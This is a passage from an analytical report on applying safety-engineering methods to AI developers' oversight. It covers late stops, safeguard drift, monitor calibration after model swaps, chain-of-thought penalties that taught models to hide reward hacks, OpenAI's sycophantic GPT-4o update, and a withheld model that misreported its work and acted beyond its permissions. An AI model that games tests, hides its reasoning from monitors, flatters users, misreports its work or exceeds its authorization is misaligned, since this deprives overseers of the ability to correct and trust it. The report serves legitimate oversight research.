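The unsafe control action they examine most closely is the oversight team stopping the agent too late, after it has produced something harmful. Their scenarios include four general causes: the team's decision procedure could be slow, the warning could be delayed or lost, it could be buried among routine data, or other software could pick up the harmful output before the stop command arrives.

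All four can occur even in a company where everything works. Suppose an agent finishes a task at 10:00 (the times in this example are invented). A reviewer approves the code at 10:15, and software automatically deploys it at 10:20. A warning about the session reaches an analyst at 10:30. This delay is realistic, since Carlucci and colleagues use a figure of about half an hour, taken from published accounts. The analyst passes the warning on at 10:40, and the oversight team decides to stop the agent at 11:00. By then the code has been running for 40 minutes, and the agent finished an hour ago.

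The command is late, and it is also the wrong one, because at 11:00 the team needs to remove the code. In this control structure, neither the team nor the engineer has an action for reversing a change, although the definition of loss of control includes being unable to reverse changes, and the description of the company mentions reversal as a response to incidents. Carlucci and colleagues kept the structure simple on purpose. An analyst inside a real company would add the action and then ask how it could also come too late, for instance after other code had come to depend on the change.

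One of their constraints offers a better remedy. If the agent works faster than people can detect a problem and intervene, the company must slow the agent down or hold back its output until oversight catches up. In the example, the software would not deploy any code until the monitoring result arrived. This delays each change by about ten minutes when nothing is wrong, and longer when a change needs investigation. Some engineers will ask for exceptions, so someone has to be responsible for the list of exceptions.

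The analysis makes a formal error in linking the late stop to the mismatch between safeguards and abilities. Stopping an agent late does not cause such a mismatch; if anything, the mismatch is a reason the stop comes late. The listed hazard that the agent outpaces detection and intervention fits much better, but the table does not link it to this entry. A company that used those links to choose which constraints to apply could overlook the one about holding back output.

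### Safeguards that weaken in ordinary use

STPA examines control actions that would be unsafe. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), developed by the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, examines harm that arises even when everyone does their job acceptably. The analyst divides the work into activities, called functions, and describes how the result of each one normally varies. Variation spreads because one function's result may be another's input, a resource it uses, or a rule that governs it. "Resonance" occurs when several small variations coincide and produce a large effect.

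Carlucci and colleagues used six functions and treated the last two in the table as stable conditions during a single coding task.

| Function | Who performs it | How the result varies |
|---|---|---|
| Develop software with an agent | Engineer | Instructions may be precise or vague |
| Write and run code | Agent | Code may be sound or subtly wrong |
| Integrate code into the codebase | Automatic checks and a human reviewer | Review may be careful or hurried |
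| Monitor the agent | Monitoring software and analysts | The result may arrive before or after the decision it should inform |
| Provide infrastructure | Platform engineers | Assumed stable |
| Set policies and permissions | Safety team, leadership and security staff | Assumed stable, except over weeks and months |

Most of the variation affects the reviewer's decision to accept or reject the code, which depends on the engineer's work, the agent's code, the review rules and, if it has arrived, the monitoring result. The policies matter for a different reason, because they govern the engineer, the agent, the reviewer and the monitoring. From this map, Carlucci and colleagues derived four patterns by which a well-designed set of safeguards could lose its effect.

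In *correlated control drift*, people relax several safeguards over the same months for the same reasons. They grant exceptions, delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and leave the review rules unchanged while the volume of code grows. An invented example shows why the correlation matters. Suppose three checks each independently miss 10% of serious flaws. All three then miss the same flaw once in a thousand cases (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If pressure to work faster raises each rate to 30%, all three miss it 27 times in a thousand. Each check's owner might tolerate a threefold increase in its miss rate, even though 27 times as many serious flaws now get past all three checks.

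*Codebase saturation* is slower. The agent reads the codebase to learn how to write new code, and the code it writes becomes part of what it reads next time. After enough cycles, the agent has written much of the code that reviewers regard as normal, including many of the tests. If the agent habitually leaves out a certain security check, its tests may not test for that check either.

In *rationale-anchored review*, an agent submits its code with an explanation. Because the reviewer reads the explanation before or alongside the code, they tend to confirm that the code does what the explanation describes instead of judging the code independently. Carlucci and colleagues argue that the pattern would affect even careful reviewers with plenty of time. A company could easily test for it by planting flaws in some changes, hiding the explanation from half of the reviewers, and comparing how many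 flaws each half finds.

### A model upgrade

The remaining pattern, *model swap discontinuity*, begins on a known date, when the company replaces the model behind the agent. The agent's way of working changes at once, but the monitoring is still calibrated to the old model. Carlucci and colleagues note that this could happen when staff get a new model before it has been fully tested or before anyone has updated the monitoring.

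Suppose, again with invented figures, that agents complete 1,000 sessions a week and the monitoring software gives each session a risk score. The analysts have time to examine 30 sessions a week, so they set the alert threshold at the score that 3% of the old model's sessions exceeded. If 12% of the new model's sessions exceed that threshold, the analysts get 120 alerts and can examine only a quarter of them. If 0.5% do, they get five alerts and most of their review time goes unused.

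The quiet week may be the more dangerous outcome. Five alerts could mean either that the new model behaves better or that the software misses more than it used to. Analysts who have been overworked for months will probably prefer the first explanation. If the software is actually missing more, their process model will be wrong, and nothing in the alerts will correct it.

Nobody can predict before training which of these will happen, because it depends on how the new model behaves. The same constraint covers both: the company must not give staff general access to a new model until the analysts have recalibrated the monitoring on that model's own sessions. The analysts can get those sessions only if some people use the model, so the company needs a limited trial, with few users and narrow permissions, in which a person examines every session. At 30 examinations a week, a trial of 300 sessions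 would take ten weeks. A manager can calculate this while planning the training run, and can then hire more analysts or settle for a smaller trial before a launch date limits the options.

Findings from the other methods make this pattern more plausible. The safety officer can allow temporary use before a full audit, so a new model could reach staff before its safeguards are in place. The published sources do not name anyone who would withdraw the model if the monitoring proved unsuitable. However, an upgrade is easier to manage than gradual drift because it gives the company an obvious occasion for a review.

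To apply FRAM to an agent, Carlucci and colleagues had to make one change. They dropped the method's usual assumption that technology varies little and people vary a lot, because an agent's results vary as much as a person's, but it works at machine speed. They also point out that FRAM deals with people and systems that are doing their best, and would not cover a model that acted strategically against its safeguards.

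### Candidates for a real company to check

Carlucci and colleagues had expected public information to be too thin for the analysis. They found it was enough to produce plausible hazards but not to confirm any. Without operational data, they could not establish whether safeguards at any developer are drifting, or how strongly an agent's explanation influences a reviewer. The lack of data matters most for FRAM, because it is designed for observing how people actually work and they applied it to descriptions of how people are supposed to work.

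Two suspected patterns were rejected. In one, an agent would have leaked information through the side effects of ordinary actions, which proved unrealistic given the assumed protections. The other, a gradual decay of the software that runs the safeguards, turned out to be a matter of ordinary software quality management. Reporting these rejections was useful because a company would learn very little from a method that confirmed every suspicion.

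Language models did much of the analysis. In the STECA, a model helped to read the concept of operations and check findings against the sources. In the FRAM, one suggested links between functions and candidate patterns. In the STPA, a model generated about 250 loss scenarios. These proved too detailed to use, so a second instance grouped them into general types. The paper says there are approximately 30 types, but its table lists 35. People reviewed the output, but Carlucci and colleagues warn that the models may have skewed which scenarios were considered at all. Reviewers would find it much harder to notice a missing scenario than to reject a bad one.

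They also warn that other analysts with the same documents would probably have drawn a different control structure and found different hazards. A second team working independently would have given some idea of how much the results vary, without needing access to any company.

They conclude that tests of a model alone would not have revealed any of the findings. That seems right, but the claim is modest, because a model test could not show who files incident reports. Comparing the findings with what the developers already know would be a more demanding test. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that much of their monitoring takes place after a session has ended, and the analysis traces the consequences. Its new contribution is mostly in the connections it draws, for instance between late monitoring and a reviewer who has to decide without the results.

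Carlucci and colleagues did not rank the findings because they thought any ranking based on public documents would look more precise than it was. A company would have to rank them using its own records of incidents and reviews. The analysis also could not settle whether to deploy an agent at all. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (2025), which Fillingham also co-wrote, explicitly sets that question aside and considers how to keep control if such systems exist.

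### What laws and company frameworks require

Companies do not have to use any of these methods. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework on how they approach ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, outside assessment, internal governance, and the risks of using their own models internally, such as a model circumventing oversight. The requirement covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 operations.

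*California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by the law firm Goodwin, describes the vetoed SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53. SB 53 also replaces SB 1047's determination about the model with a description of what the company does. The company can write that description before it has trained anything, which bears on the objection to analysis before training.

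SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with certain weapons, commits what would be a serious crime or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. The law does not prescribe a method for finding hazards, so a developer can organize its assessment around that list without mapping its own controllers.

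The law defines a reportable incident more narrowly than the STPA defines hazards. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, though a separate provision covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. If an agent made changes too fast for the staff to stop, but nobody was hurt, the company would probably have nothing to report under these provisions. In STAMP's terms, the company would be in a hazardous state and still have time to act, like Google in the weeks before its quota outage. The law does require summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, and such a state might appear there.

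The European Union comes closer to requiring a method. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code of practice that developers of the most advanced models can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to identify risks by listing possible ones, analyzing the nature and sources of each, deciding which ones their model poses, and adding those the chapter specifies. They then develop scenarios for each risk, model it with "at least state-of-the-art" methods, and estimate its probability and severity.

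The chapter does not name a method for any of this. STPA could supply the scenarios, and some of the information the chapter tells companies to gather, such as reviews of training data and records of past incidents, does not depend on the model. But STPA does not produce probabilities, so a company would need another method for the estimate. Because the chapter accepts qualitative answers, such as "unlikely" combined with "high" impact, a company can complete the task, but its answer is no better founded.

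A "structured process" can also mean much less than STPA. *Safety & Security Framework* (2025), published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is a template for complying with the code. Its structured process is to assess four categories of risk (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation) and then look for any others that the model's capabilities suggest. This is a sensible checklist, but it offers no help in finding those other risks. In STPA, an analyst who forgets to ask what happens if a stop command comes late leaves an empty cell in a table that a colleague can see.

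The STPA of internal deployment that the worked example drew on found in June 2025 that no frontier developer described a structured approach to hazards in detail. The main frameworks have all changed since then, but only slightly on this point. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the requirements of SB 53 and the European code, refers to "a variety of structured processes" for identifying risks but does not name one. It makes an entire subsidiary responsible for complying with SB 53. It is more specific about its own upkeep. Seven people or groups may propose changes, and a legal team oversees them, but this does not give each rule that restricts an agent an owner.

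Anthropic's policy requires each risk report to explain how it chose which catastrophic risks to assess, so readers can at least dispute the choice. The policy's main text gives no method for finding those risks, and the first Anthropic risk report under this version of the policy focuses on a few "particularly salient" ones. Anthropic also writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, which is a version of the objection to early analysis. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) likewise starts from levels of capability. A newsletter's review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed several of the latest changes but found the new governance section thin.

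A developer that wanted to name a method could cite the STPA standard that SAE International, an engineering standards body, published for all industries in March 2025. SB 53 already requires companies to describe how they incorporate national and international standards. Citing the standard would not prove that the analysis was good, but it would let an auditor ask to see the control structure and the table of unsafe control actions.

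Such an audit would still miss gradual drift, because a framework can remain accurate on paper while the safeguards weaken. Carlucci and colleagues therefore recommend that regulators consider requiring regular operational figures, such as the time from an alert to an intervention, the volume of agent-written code relative to reviewers' capacity, and the number and age of exceptions to the rules. They propose publishing only summaries and giving the full data to an auditor in confidence, because some of the figures would help an attacker. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all its critical AI development work and have AI search them for problems, as part of its preparations for AI that can automate research. Logs like these could supply many of the figures, provided that someone outside the team being logged is responsible for reading them.

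## A training penalty applied to the wrong text: Google in 2026

A company can monitor a coding agent by inspecting the code it produces and reading the notes it writes as it works. Those notes are less useful if training has taught the model to leave things out. Google described a case of this in October 2026, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). According to the paper, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning during a training run. Dragan and Popa cite the case to explain why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

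### Reward, penalty and written reasoning

In reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method used for the insulin controller, a grader scores each attempt and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The grader may be an ordinary program or another language model. The score is called the reward, and a penalty is a deduction from it.

Many models also write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Graders normally score only the result, so a model gains nothing directly by making its reasoning look good. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that the reasoning may therefore contain things that training has discouraged in the answers, such as an intention to misbehave. A monitoring program can look for these things.

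A shortcut, or "reward hack", is a way to earn the reward without doing the task properly. For example, a model that has to repair a program might alter the tests so that the broken program passes. Suppose, using invented figures, that passing the tests earns 10 points and the grader deducts 6 for a shortcut. An honest attempt succeeds half the time, so it earns 5 points on average. The best strategy then depends on what the grader reads.

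| What the model does | Points if the grader judges the finished work | Points if the grader judges the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Makes an honest attempt | 5 | 5 |
| Takes a shortcut and mentions it | 4 | 4 |
| Takes a shortcut and does not mention it | 4 | 10 |

If the grader catches every shortcut in the finished work, as in the middle column, honesty earns the highest reward. In the last column, the silent shortcut earns twice the reward of an honest attempt. This can affect the model even if it doesn't intend to deceive, because attempts that happen not to mention the shortcut score higher and the algorithm makes them more common.

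### Fewer words about shortcuts, but more shortcuts

Cheng (2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of forum posts. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Google analyzed it afterwards to estimate how training affected written reasoning. During training, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took silently rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

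If the 26% increase reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the beginning there were 126 at the end. Silent shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the ones the model mentioned fell from about 89 to 80. Someone who tracked only the vocabulary would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had grown by a quarter. Use of the vocabulary also fell by 61%, which is odd because openly mentioned shortcuts fell by only about 10%. The model may have described the remaining ones more briefly or in other words, or the two measures may count different things.

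Google also looked at a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the grader. The vocabulary stayed roughly constant in that run, so the penalty probably caused the decline in the first one. However, this comparison covers only two runs, and they may have differed in other ways.

Many people at Google knew about the danger. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) write that one highlight for their safety team at Google DeepMind was that the field had come to see readable reasoning as worth preserving. But a training program passes on whatever text its configuration specifies, regardless of what other teams at the company have published.

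### The same error at Anthropic and OpenAI

Other developers have disclosed more about where such errors occur and how they are found. In April 2026, Anthropic reported a technical error in some of the environments (sets of tasks and the software that runs and scores them) it had used to train Claude Mythos Preview. The error let the scoring code see the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. It affected only office tasks, tasks that involve using a computer's graphical interface, and a small set of science and mathematics environments. It had also affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic did not know how far the error had changed the final model's reasoning, but thought it might have somewhat affected the model's ability to keep secrets or to reason without showing its reasoning.

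Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT means chain of thought) describes two earlier errors of this kind at Anthropic. In one, a separate fault exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning to the graders in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. The other, with Opus 4, seems to have happened because Anthropic had unclear priorities about whether to keep reasoning away from the graders.

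According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, OpenAI found the same mistake by building an automatic detector and scanning past training runs. The affected grader had scored 1.5% of the attempts in part of the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking, a released model. The scan came after the release, so the time to measure was already too long to satisfy the delay inequality.

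Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, offers what it calls wild speculation about the cause at Anthropic. It suggests that many groups write environments in parallel, that any of them can make the mistake, and that perhaps nobody was responsible for making sure they all avoided it. If so, the fault resembles the one in the composite company's list of permitted commands, where someone reviewed each exception but nobody reviewed the whole list.

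### The incident in terms of CAST

A CAST analyst would find at least two control loops in Google's run, one above the other. The table reconstructs them. The beliefs in its last row would explain the error, but an investigator would have to confirm them by interviewing the staff and reading the code.

| Part of the loop | Lower loop | Upper loop |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | The training program, including its grader | The staff who set up the run |
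| Controlled process | The model | The training program |
| Control action | Giving a reward or a penalty | Choosing the text that each grader receives |
| Feedback | The text of each attempt | Samples of what the graders actually received |
| Process model | An attempt that mentions no shortcut contains none | The grader receives only the finished work |

In the lower loop, the training program penalizes the model for mentioning shortcuts in its reasoning but still gives full reward for shortcuts it doesn't mention. This is the loop's unsafe control action, and it belongs under "provided" in a table of such actions. The resulting hazard is that the company relies on written reasoning that training has made less informative.

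A companion entry under "not provided" records that the training program does not penalize a shortcut the model leaves out of its reasoning. An engineer who recorded only that entry might respond by increasing the penalty. If the grader still judged the reasoning, a larger penalty would increase the pressure on the model to omit shortcuts from it.

In the upper loop, the staff give the grader text it should not have, and this action also belongs under "provided". Google's run probably led to no loss, since no product depended on it, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI had affected models in use. Correcting the code does not undo what a model has already learned. Redwood Research adds that a later model may inherit the habit if the company trains it partly on the earlier model's output.

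Here the control action, a training penalty, corrupts the feedback and makes it look like success, whereas in Google's quota outage the program that cut the quotas did not cause the error in the usage figure. A penalty could corrupt feedback in the same way at the Aerospace Corporation. If superiors marked line managers down for negative items in the weekly reports, the managers could leave those items out, and the reports would quickly improve even if the problems remained.

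CAST also requires the analyst to explain why the upper loop did not correct the lower one. Ashby's conditions for control help separate the cases at Anthropic. With Opus 4, the company apparently lacked the goal, because it had not clearly decided to hide the model's reasoning from the graders. It needed to make that decision before inspection could find a violation. In the later cases it had the goal but lacked observability, and it needed a test to show what text the scoring code could access.

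### A constraint and a check that needs no forecast

The first constraint is that a grader must receive only the text that the company wants it to grade. The second is that if a grader has received a model's reasoning, the company must find out before it releases the model, and must not treat clean-looking reasoning as evidence of good behaviour until it has measured the effect.

Redwood Research suggests reading 100 random samples of the exact input to the graders. If 8% of episodes are affected, the chance that all 100 samples are clean is 0.92^100, or about one in 4,000. But the inspector has to know what to look for, and the method works badly for rare faults. If 0.01% of episodes are affected, 100 samples have about a 1% chance of including an affected one, and the inspector would need about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance.

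Sampling by environment would be more efficient. The exposure comes from the way an environment's software is written, so one or two samples from each environment should reveal it, even if that environment rarely comes up in training. This works only if the software passes on the same kinds of text each time and somebody has a complete list of environments.

Redwood Research also proposes a test that a company can automate. The company replaces the reasoning in a finished attempt with something different, leaves everything else unchanged, and runs the grader again. A language-model grader may give the same text slightly different scores, so the engineers first measure that variation and then look for larger changes. But a grader could pass this test if it receives the reasoning and mostly ignores it, as OpenAI's apparently did. A stricter version is to put a unique string in the reasoning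 and search the grader's input for it. That test does not depend on the score, although a program that summarizes the reasoning before passing it on might remove the string.

A company can do all this before the run starts, without knowing what the new model will learn, by using transcripts from an older model or even text an engineer has typed. Anthropic already examines its environments before training for exploitable rewards and for prompts that do not match the reward, so it could add this check to that review. Redwood Research, an outsider, estimates that a process to catch faulty environments fairly reliably would take a couple of person-weeks to build. Even ten times as much work would be small for a company that trains frontier models.

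Passing the check does not guarantee that the reasoning is informative. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that training can distort reasoning in two ways even when the grader sees only the output. First, a model that learns to produce safe-looking answers may generalize and produce safe-looking reasoning too. Second, because the model's reasoning influences the answer that follows, safe-looking reasoning can make a safe-looking answer more likely, so the algorithm reinforces both. Redwood Research suspects that this kind of indirect pressure has affected Anthropic's models more than the accidents have.

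### The experiments that make the error serious

The control structure doesn't show how much harm the error does. An analyst who knew nothing about the research could reasonably take it for a harmless slip or even an improvement, since a grader that reads the reasoning has more evidence of cheating than one that reads only the answer. In the sorting used for the worked example, records are enough to establish that the error occurred, but understanding why it matters requires training science.

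The main evidence came from OpenAI in 2025. Its researchers found that reasoning models exploited flaws in the tests while training on programming tasks. The Decoder describes a model that replaced 19 project files with non-functional duplicates until every test passed. Such plans often appeared openly in the models' reasoning, where a second model, acting as a monitor, could detect them. The researchers then reduced a model's reward when the monitor found a plan to cheat in its reasoning. The models kept exploiting shortcuts but learned to hide their intentions, and the monitor could no longer detect much of the cheating.

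Google's accident produced the same pattern without a planned experiment, which makes the result more convincing. Not every exposure necessarily does this much damage. Shah and Farquhar mention that their team has developed a framework for judging when a developer can train on reasoning without seriously threatening its readability. A central consideration is whether the reward for the text conflicts with the reward for the result. A model could number its steps as required and still describe a shortcut in one of them, but it cannot obey a rule against mentioning shortcuts and also describe the one it is taking. If shortcuts still earn reward, the model stops describing them. An analyst can identify this conflict from the two rewards before training, but cannot tell how large the effect will be.

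*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) also disputes that the damage is inevitable. It treats readability as something developers can train for, and investigates rewarding a closer link between a model's reasoning and its output. The paper acknowledges that, in the extreme, this could lead a model to just repeat its output in its reasoning.

OpenAI's accident seems to have been milder than Google's. Showing the grader the model's reasoning had no easily measured effect on its scores, and OpenAI's measure of how well a monitor can read the model stayed fairly constant. Redwood Research's reviewer accepts this as moderately strong evidence but describes a case it would miss. Suppose the model mentioned wanting power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marked it down only in those. Since 1.5% of attempts were affected, that would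 be 15 attempts in a million (the review gives 150 because of a misplaced decimal point). Neither measurement would detect so few, but in a very large run they might be enough to teach the model to stop mentioning power. The reviewer estimated perhaps a 3% chance that the training had suppressed something like this.

What a model can conceal also depends on the task. Korbak and colleagues distinguish reasoning that a model must write down to complete a long series of steps from reasoning that it merely tends to write down. Redwood Research expects accidental penalties to affect mainly the second kind. A model could easily write a false test result without mentioning it in its reasoning, because this takes little planning, but a long and complicated sabotage would be harder to carry out without written reasoning. Korbak and colleagues suggest that a developer might go back to an earlier checkpoint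 if a model's reasoning becomes less readable during training. To choose one, the developer would need to have measured readability throughout the run, starting before anyone discovered the error.

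## Releasing and withholding models: OpenAI in 2025 and 2026

Google's faulty penalty did not affect a released product, but a different mistake in OpenAI's training rewards did. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users so much. In September 2026, OpenAI tested a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and decided not to release it. Both times, the company faced the decision assigned to the release board in the worked example.

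### An update that flattered its users

AI researchers call this fault sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* of July 2025 describes it as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, often through overly flattering or agreeable answers. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that, besides flattering users, the GPT-4o update validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

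OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Staff watched early usage over the weekend, and by Sunday could see that the model was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night they removed much of the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

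In terms of the delay inequality, OpenAI took about three days to measure and decide, and another day to finish acting. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first post-mortem. Anyone the model talked into a rash decision could have acted on it the same evening. A faster rollback would have reduced the number of people affected but could not have protected the first of them, so most of the protection had to come from the decision whether to release the model.

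The problem started with the mix of reward signals OpenAI uses to train its models. These signals reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI wrote in its first post-mortem, on 29 April, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The update also included other changes, such as better use of memory and fresher data. Three days later, OpenAI published a fuller explanation. Its early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

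To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an honest answer scores three points higher in training than a flattering one, and each of two changes cuts that lead by two points. An engineer who tested the changes separately would have approved both, because the honest answer still leads by one point after either change alone. Together, the changes put the flattering answer one point ahead, and training makes flattery more common.

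### The evidence for release

OpenAI tested the combined model before launch. Automated evaluations measured its mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. Experts on the staff also talked to it, in what they called "vibe checks". Safety evaluations mostly tested for harm that a malicious user might do with the model's help. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing the results with those for the old one.

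The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. No test measured sycophancy. OpenAI says it then had to decide whether to withhold the update on the testers' subjective impressions alone, and that it launched because of the positive signals from users. It now calls this the wrong decision.

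Only some of this evidence could stop a launch. OpenAI describes the safety evaluations as blocking, but it had used its tests for deception and hallucination (confidently stating false things) mostly to track progress. The people in charge could also consider the expert testers' impressions of the model's personality, but were not formally required to act on them.

### The unsafe control action and its causes

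In STPA's format, the unsafe control action is "OpenAI releases an update to all ChatGPT users when the updated model encourages their harmful beliefs and impulses". It belongs in the category of control actions that are hazardous when provided.

The entry also needs a hazard, and none of the three in the worked example fits. H1 concerns safeguards that do not match a model's *measured* abilities, but flattery is a tendency, not an ability, and OpenAI had not measured it. H2 concerns a model that has moved too far from its last evaluated version, but OpenAI had evaluated this one. H3 concerns personal records in the training data. The analyst could add a fourth, "A model in use breaks the company's own rules for its behaviour". This hazard does not mention sycophancy, and an analyst could have written it before OpenAI trained the update.

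In one loss scenario, decision-makers receive feedback but give it no weight. The testers' doubts reached the people who decided on the launch, but the decision rule let favourable numbers override them. The testers had not identified the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Cancelling a launch whenever an employee has a bad feeling about it would be impractical, but a company could delay the launch while somebody investigates the objection. OpenAI had released five major updates of this sort in the year since GPT-4o's launch. Even if testers had objected to all five, holding each for a week would have meant five weeks of delay in total.

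Another scenario is that the favourable A/B test results were misleading. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks were part of both the new training reward and the test, and a model trained to earn approval is likely to do well in a test of approval, whether it has become more useful or only more flattering. The test's other measurements, users' preferences in side-by-side comparisons and their usage patterns, also mostly reflected what people enjoyed. The release decision therefore relied on feedback that the training had been designed to improve. Google's penalty did similar damage to a model's written reasoning, but it resulted from a configuration error, whereas OpenAI had chosen both the reward and the test.

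Some feedback never reached the release decision. OpenAI had researchers studying mirroring, in which a model imitates the user, and emotional reliance. Their work was not yet part of the release process, so the process included no evaluation from the people with the most relevant knowledge.

The company's process model was also out of date. OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle, so it did not announce it in advance. It also had not fully recognized that many more people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. This shift made flattery more dangerous even without any change to the model, because a flattering answer about whether to leave a marriage can do more lasting damage than one about a spreadsheet.

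### A model withheld

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. The model wrote better than the company's earlier models and more often finished difficult tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, that it did worse than its predecessor in two areas. It was more deceptive, and was not always honest about what it had or had not done. It also had a problem with "scope authorization", meaning it would proceed without asking permission and sometimes try to use outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

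Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorized behaviour. The persistence and the unauthorized behaviour seem to have been closely related. Many users would presumably have liked an agent that finishes the job without asking questions, so an A/B test might have favoured this model too, at least until an agent did something its user had not wanted.

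| Part of the release loop | GPT-4o update, April 2025 | GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | People whom OpenAI's post-mortems do not name | OpenAI, with Jain giving the reasons |
| Feedback in favour | Good automated evaluations and a popular trial with users | Better performance on long tasks and in writing |
| Feedback against | Some testers felt that something was slightly off | Worse results on deception and scope authorization, and concerns from researchers |
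| Authority to refuse | Safety evaluations could block a launch, but testers' impressions of behaviour could not | Poor alignment results were enough to stop the launch |
| Decision | Release to all users | No release |

The clearest difference between the two years is in how OpenAI treated deception. In 2025, it already had tests for deception but did not generally let them block a launch, whereas in 2026 deception was one of the two reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. The tests had also become more specific. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September for the model's predecessor, covers deception in coding, the model's behaviour when its search tool is broken, whether it respects warnings, and an attempt to forecast misbehaviour by simulating the coding work of OpenAI's own staff. Without such results to compare it with, nobody could have called GPT-6.1 Astra a step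 backwards.

It is harder to establish who had the power to refuse. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The framework deals with severe harms such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, so an update that changed a chatbot's personality fell outside its main concern. In May 2026, OpenAI still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August, the company was rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). GPT-6.1 Astra therefore came up for release while the rules were changing.

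OpenAI described its newer arrangements that November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model now passes through three stages: research in a closed environment, use by staff, and release to the public. It must pass a safety review before each move, and OpenAI may withhold it if the evidence is too weak. According to a Japanese summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), the Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions and the board committee oversees them. An analyst would want to know who decides whether the group checks a particular decision, because the check is weak if the team that wants to launch can choose. The description appeared seven weeks after the shelving, so it may not match the procedure OpenAI used in September.

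OpenAI cancelled the shelved model's launch in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent, but this may not have ended staff use of the model. A model used by staff can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code, so a tendency to exceed its instructions is also dangerous inside the company. Jain said that OpenAI wanted its models to be safe both inside the company and with users. To enforce this, the company needs separate control actions for ending staff use and cancelling a public launch, because someone who only cancels the launch may believe that staff have also stopped using the model.

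The decision to shelve the model reflects well on OpenAI's release process, but other pressures may have contributed. The company had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorization. Beaumont also notes that the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. A harder test would be a model with similar results at a time without these pressures, when a competitor had just launched a better one. Outsiders also cannot tell how much harm the decision prevented, because the public never used the model.

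### Repaired control loops and new tests

After each of these periods of trouble, OpenAI announced changes. Some altered who makes decisions and what information they receive, and others gave the company a new way to examine a model.

| Change | Announced | What it alters |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour problems can block a launch even when user tests look good | 2025 | The decision rule |
| Evaluations for sycophancy become part of the release process | 2025 | The tests of the model |
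| Volunteers try some updates before launch and comment on them | 2025 | Feedback before the decision |
| OpenAI announces small updates too, with their known limitations | 2025 | Feedback after release |
| A model must pass a review before staff use it and again before release | 2026 | The points at which someone can refuse |
| A model must take alignment tests before staff use it outside the closed environment | 2026 | The tests of the model |
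| A central system stops a research model within 35 seconds of an order | 2026 | The path from the order to the model |

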